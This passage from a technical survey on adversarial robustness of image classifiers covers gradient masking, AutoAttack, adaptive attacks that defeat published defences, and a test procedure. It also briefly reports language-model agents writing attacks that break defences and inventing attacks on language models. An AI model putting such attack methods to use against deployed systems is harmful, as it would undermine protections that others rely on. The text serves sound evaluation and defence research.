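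Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks on ImageNet with random settings instead of optimised ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy and the l-infinity-trained one 40.6%. The adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy seems to explain most of this difference, since the two networks kept 73% and 74% of their clean accuracy, respectively. Relative to clean accuracy, adversarial training therefore neither helped nor hurt much against random distortions.

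In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues collected unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A perturbation budget does not apply to these pictures, because nobody has changed them. Casper and colleagues cite the photographs as a reminder that robustness to the attacks used in training does not guarantee robustness to other difficult inputs.

### Why a stable network can still be misled

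Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on patterns that a small perturbation can alter, but not for relying on a large object that happens to accompany a class in the training pictures, such as the noodles that made InceptionV1 mistake frying pans for woks. No change of 8/255 can add or remove a plate of noodles, so noodles are both useful and robust features by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

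Suppose a network scores a picture using two cues, the shape of the pan and the presence of noodles. Each cue is +1 if it suggests "wok" and -1 if it suggests "frying pan", and the network's answer is "wok" if the total is positive:

$$s = 1.0 \times \text{shape} + 1.5 \times \text{noodles}$$

An empty frying pan scores -1.0 - 1.5 = -2.5. If a perturbation within the budget can shift each cue by at most 0.05, it can raise the score by at most 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125, a twentieth of the increase needed to reach zero. Pasting in noodles changes the second cue from -1 to +1, which raises the score to -1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5. The network then misclassifies the frying pan as a wok, and it makes the same error on a real photograph of noodles in a frying pan.

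More adversarial training of the same kind would not correct this. The attacked copy of a training picture contains the same objects as the original, so noodles still predict the label just as well. The network might rely on noodles more if training forces it to stop using fragile textures that had helped it distinguish the two pans.

### Training on visible changes

Casper and colleagues tried training on feature-level attacks. They chose five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, and trained the network to tell the two classes in each pair apart, using sets of 1,024 pictures for each pair. Half the pictures in each class had an adversarial feature, so the network could not use the presence of a patch as a clue.

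Accuracy rose by an average of 42 percentage points. The gain was 60 points for patches, 32 for region attacks (which alter one block of the generated picture), and 33 for channel attacks (which alter textures throughout the picture). The largest gain was 69 points, for patches on pictures of scuba divers and snorkels.

These gains probably refer only to the attacked pictures. A gain of 69 points means accuracy started at 31% or less, but a network that classified the clean half correctly would have scored at least 50% on the whole set. Casper and colleagues do not describe a new attack on the network after this training, so it may have learned to ignore the patches it had seen while remaining vulnerable to others. Because they trained on visible features, their result is not evidence that training on *small* perturbations protects against such features.

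Broader training has brought moderate gains on Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training at 4/255 averaged 37.3% accuracy. Adding PixMix, which mixes other patterns into the training pictures, raised this to 45.1% and also improved clean accuracy. A method that learns to generate training noise for several norms at once reached 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for l-infinity training at 8/255. On 100 ImageNet classes, training against changes limited by perceptual distance scored 26.2%, barely better than the 25.0% from l2 training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features brought it to 29.5%.

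### Defences that change the features

Adversarial training may reduce feature overlap as a side effect, but some defences are designed to change a network's features directly. RobustBench lists several, all tested with small perturbations on CIFAR-10. One, *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, pushes the internal representations of different classes apart. Its accuracy was 89.16% on clean images but 0.28% under AutoAttack. Another defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.40% after a longer search with two of AutoAttack's component attacks.

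MeanSparse removes small variations in the activations of a network that has already had adversarial training. When its inventors added it to the best CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack appeared to rise from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, the added step interferes with gradients, and an adaptive attack that approximates them reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. On a second network, accuracy appeared to rise from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 68.94%.

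## How should robustness be evaluated when attacks target features?

A network's measured robust accuracy, like that of MeanSparse, depends on which attacks the testers try. It is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because adding another attack can lower the number of images the network still classifies correctly but never raise it.

Robust accuracy against a set of attacks is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack, because an attacker can try them all on each image and keep whichever works. In an invented example with 1,000 test images, a network classifies 700 correctly under one attack, 720 under a second and 600 under a third, but only 540 under all three. Its robust accuracy is 54%, although the average of the separate figures is 67%. Even the 60% accuracy under the strongest attack is too high, because the network misclassifies 60 of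 those 600 images under at least one of the other attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend this image-by-image count. Let $s_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $x_i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy against a set of attacks $A$ is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a \in A}\ s_a(x_i)$$

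Readers can't use separate results to work out how many images survive all three attacks. With the same totals of 700, 720 and 600, that number could be anything from 20 to 600.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proof that at least 93.32% of test images would be classified correctly after any change within the budget. Their attacks left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. At the time, networks with such proofs were much less robust on CIFAR-10 with large budgets than adversarially trained networks.

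### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if following the gradient no longer leads to adversarial images, even though such images still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The table shows the three causes of gradient masking they identified.

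| Problem | Example | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | A step that rounds pixel values | Run the step normally, but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
| The gradient varies at random | Random resizing before classification | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes | A long loop that cleans the image first | Search over a different set of variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the loop |

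One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. A value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defence's inventors tested it with an attack designed for such rows and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, less than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

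Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The test with no limit is easy to interpret because an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 128/255 can turn every picture plain grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing against a competent attack. But a defence can pass all five tests and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the list as conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

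Masking can also happen by accident. Suppose a network has two classes and the correct logit leads by 2. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, but it lowers the probability of the wrong class from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients of this kind in small convolutional networks trained to read ballot marks, none of which had a defence designed to hide gradients.

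### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that didn't depend on the tester's choice of settings. AutoAttack runs four fixed attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives them all:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, returning to the best image found so far.
- Auto-PGD with a ratio loss divides the gap between two logits by another gap between logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 makes no difference.
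- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, changes square regions and keeps the changes that help.

The next table shows why one attack is not enough. It compares four CIFAR-10 defences: the network of Mądry and colleagues, the defences of Atzmon and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues, and k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. The budgets are 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal.

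| Defence | Accuracy its inventors reported | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

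The last defence would have seemed the most robust of the four if it had been tested only with the usual loss. One of the warning signs appeared on k-winners-take-all, where a random search without gradients beat every gradient attack.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 defended networks without random components were less accurate than originally reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

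### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined, though nearly all the inventors had already tried their own adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

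Tramèr and colleagues also re-tested k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the loss is nearly flat for a very short distance and then jumps, and the gradient describes only the flat part. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to estimate the general slope across many jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy under attack was 0.16%, compared with the reported 50.0%. The network had also had adversarial training, which normally leaves accuracy above 40% against perturbations of this size, so adding the defence had made it less robust.

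Another of the thirteen defences tries to detect adversarial images by adding noise to an image and checking whether the logits move unusually far. Its inventors reported a 71.4% detection rate. PGD makes the network abnormally confident, which triggers the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and matched its logits, as Sabour and colleagues had done with internal layers. The detector then detected only 17% of the attacked images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, it detected none. A test that includes only attacks on the final label can therefore miss a defence's main weakness.

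Adaptive attacks also need tuning. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes an attack on a defended CLIP model that raises the classification loss while trying to avoid a detector. With no weight on avoiding the detector, the model kept 39.6% accuracy on ImageNet. A weight of 0.1 reduced this to 27.2%, but a weight of 1 raised it to 34.7% because the attack then gave too little weight to changing the label. Anyone who tried only the largest weight would have overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by at least 7.5 percentage points.

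### Recent re-tests

The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence combines predictions from several internal layers, using noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It looked promising partly because attacks on it produced recognisable features, such as cat-like shapes when the target was "cat". In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

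| Attack, each row adding to the one before from PGD onwards | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Computed on a copy that takes a plain average of the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The biggest single drop came from replacing the defence's unusual way of combining layers, which had been masking the gradients. The network was still easy to fool even though its gradients contained recognisable features, as those of most robust networks do.

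The attackers also made a mistake in their first version. Each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images to disk and checking them with a separate program that contains no attack code.

Diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it before classification, are also difficult to test. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a later test with full gradients measured about 46.84%. A common testing shortcut assumes that the purifier returns nearly the same image it received. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this works acceptably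 for JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, which noticeably change even clean images.

The result also depends on the threat model. In *TARO* (2026), a version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy against an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes under a limit on perceptual distance. The attacker could make changes that an l-infinity limit would forbid, so this result is consistent with the 46.84%.

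Some defences survive attacks adapted to them. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares purifiers that compress and rebuild the image. One lost its robustness when the attack used a substitute gradient, while another, which rebuilds more realistic images, lost little. Researchers have also begun to publish unfavourable tests of their own defences. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports about 80% to 84% accuracy against transferred attacks, but only 13% to 18% against an attack that knows the defence.

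### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim by giving language-model agents the code for 51 published defence implementations and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent had to write a program that produced adversarial images within the perturbation budget, and it succeeded if the defended model's accuracy on those images fell below half its accuracy on clean ones.

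The best single agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It ran 31 of them correctly, obtained a gradient for 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13 and an iterative one on 11. Most failures therefore came from the code rather than the final search. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. In the conference version, published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that several agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

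Those models are well behind current ones, so agents can probably break more defences now. *Claudini* describes agents whose invented attacks on language models outperformed existing methods, though it doesn't cover images. An agent's success is easy to check by testing whether the attacked images fool the network within the budget, but its failure is still weak evidence of robustness.

### Who decides the correct label?

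All of these tests assume that the original label still applies to the attacked image. If someone pastes a traffic light over a picture of a bee, the picture contains two objects. The label "fly" would be wrong, but "traffic light" would be reasonable, and a classifier limited to one label can't output both correct ones.

The scoring rule can change the result considerably. Suppose a network is tested on 200 pictures that each show a bee and a traffic light, and it labels 120 "bee", 50 "traffic light" and 30 "fly". Its accuracy is 60% if only "bee" counts as correct, but 85% if "traffic light" counts too. Testers could report both figures, or count an attack as successful only when the label matches nothing in the picture.

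| Way of limiting the attack | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | A program can check it exactly, and tiny changes leave the true label alone | A large budget can change the object, while a harmless sticker may exceed a small one |
| Fixed inserted area | It is easy to repeat, and most of the picture stays the same | The insert may hide the bee or become the main object |
| Human judgement | It measures directly what people see | It costs money, people disagree, and the answer depends on the question |

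A square covering 1/16 of the picture is small compared with an elephant but may cover a whole bee, so fixing the square's area doesn't guarantee that the original object remains visible.

### SCOOTER: asking people

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a stricter definition of an unrestricted adversarial example than the usual one. It starts from a picture with exactly one correct label, which the network gets right. After a change that no pixel norm describes, three conditions must hold:

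1. Most people still give the picture its original label.
2. The network gives a different one.
3. On average, people rate changed pictures as no more or less "modified" than real ones, within a tolerance.

The pasted traffic light doesn't fit this definition well. It may leave the picture with two correct labels, and people can usually see that someone has added it.

The researchers used six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, starting from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed one object. SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool changed colours, while DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP used diffusion models. AdvPP samples pictures that stay close to one photograph but that the classifier misclassifies. Of 599 people invited, 346 passed the checks for colour vision, comprehension and attention. A separate group judged each attack, and each person rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures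 from -2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

A study that finds no significant difference between two sets of pictures may have too few participants to detect one. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2.

| Attack | Success on the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
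|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | -1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | -1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | -1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | -1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | -0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | -1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks came close to the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the network is unrelated to how well it escapes notice. But their figures suggest a trade-off, since the most successful attack was the easiest to notice and the least successful was the hardest. The rank correlation between success and the gap is about 0.7, but six attacks are too few to confirm a trade-off. An adversarially trained network may also force attackers to make larger changes than an ordinary one would.

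Automated measures were a poor substitute for human judgement. A score combining eight of them ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found it the most obvious attack. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated 96% of real pictures as real but recognised only 29% of AdvPP's pictures as modified. Testing an attack with GPT-4o would cost at most about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people.

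The ratings address only the third condition. Participants judged whether someone had modified a picture, not what it showed, so the study doesn't establish that the original label still applied. People can recognise a lizard even when it has obviously been recoloured, while a natural-looking picture from ACA may no longer clearly show the original object. For visible features, it would be more useful to ask people to name every object they see and then choose the main one, without telling them the network's answer.

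### A test procedure

A test of robustness to feature-based attacks could proceed as follows.

1. **State the threat model.** Include a rule for deciding the correct label. For a defence with random components, also say how many attempts the attacker gets. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of an error, 20 attempts produce at least one error 64% of the time.
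2. **Separate the images.** Use one set to choose layers, patches and settings, and another to measure the result.
3. **Run norm-bounded attacks.** Start with AutoAttack, at several budgets. Trimming it to save time affects the result slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of its four attacks, fewer steps and a quarter of the images, and got figures about half a point higher than RobustBench.
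4. **Attack internal layers under the same norm limit.** Include an attack that copies another image's activations and one that suppresses important features, such as FIA. Try several layers, since the best one varies.
5. **Run patch and copy/paste attacks.** Fix the inserted area in advance. Try optimised patches, generated ones and natural objects, and keep the original object visible.
6. **Adapt every attack to the defence.** If the defence cleans the image, detects unusual activations or adds noise, the attack has to take this into account. This applies to the patches as much as to the small perturbations.
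7. **Check the attacks.** Run them for longer and see whether accuracy keeps falling. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences on web pages, a longer attack with one extra restart cost one defence another 15 points, though on only 20 pages. Another check is to retrain the last layer so that every image has a known adversarial neighbour, which a good attack should find. The original tests of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found only 60% of them.
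8. **Add controls.** Compare each perturbation with random noise of the same size. Compare each inserted object with a grey square and with ordinary objects that shouldn't favour the target class, all of the same size and in the same position.
9. **Score each image by its worst result.** Do this separately for each threat model before combining them.
10. **Report selection and failures.** Give the number of patches, objects, layers and class pairs tried, as well as those that worked.

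The controls help to explain why a network fails, but they shouldn't reduce the number of failures counted against it. Suppose a chosen object changes the network's label on 250 of 1,000 pictures, and harmless objects of the same size change it on 80. All 250 count against the network's robustness. The difference of 170 is the evidence that the chosen feature matters, since covering part of the picture might account for the other 80.

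Combining threat models can give very low scores. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, each at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. The separate results are worth keeping because a single combined score would not show whether a network failed against every attack or only at one extreme setting.

### Failures the tests could miss

Even a careful test samples only a few of the objects that an attacker could insert. Suppose a tester pastes 300 randomly chosen objects into a picture and none changes the label. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such objects would work. But an attacker with 100,000 objects to choose from could still have nearly 1,000 that work, and needs only one. A search guided by the network's activations, such as SNAFUE, would improve the tester's odds of finding one.

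Robust accuracy also doesn't show why a network fails. A network might fail an internal-layer attack because its feature directions overlap, because it relies on fragile patterns in the training data, or because many small effects add up, and its robust accuracy could be the same in each case.
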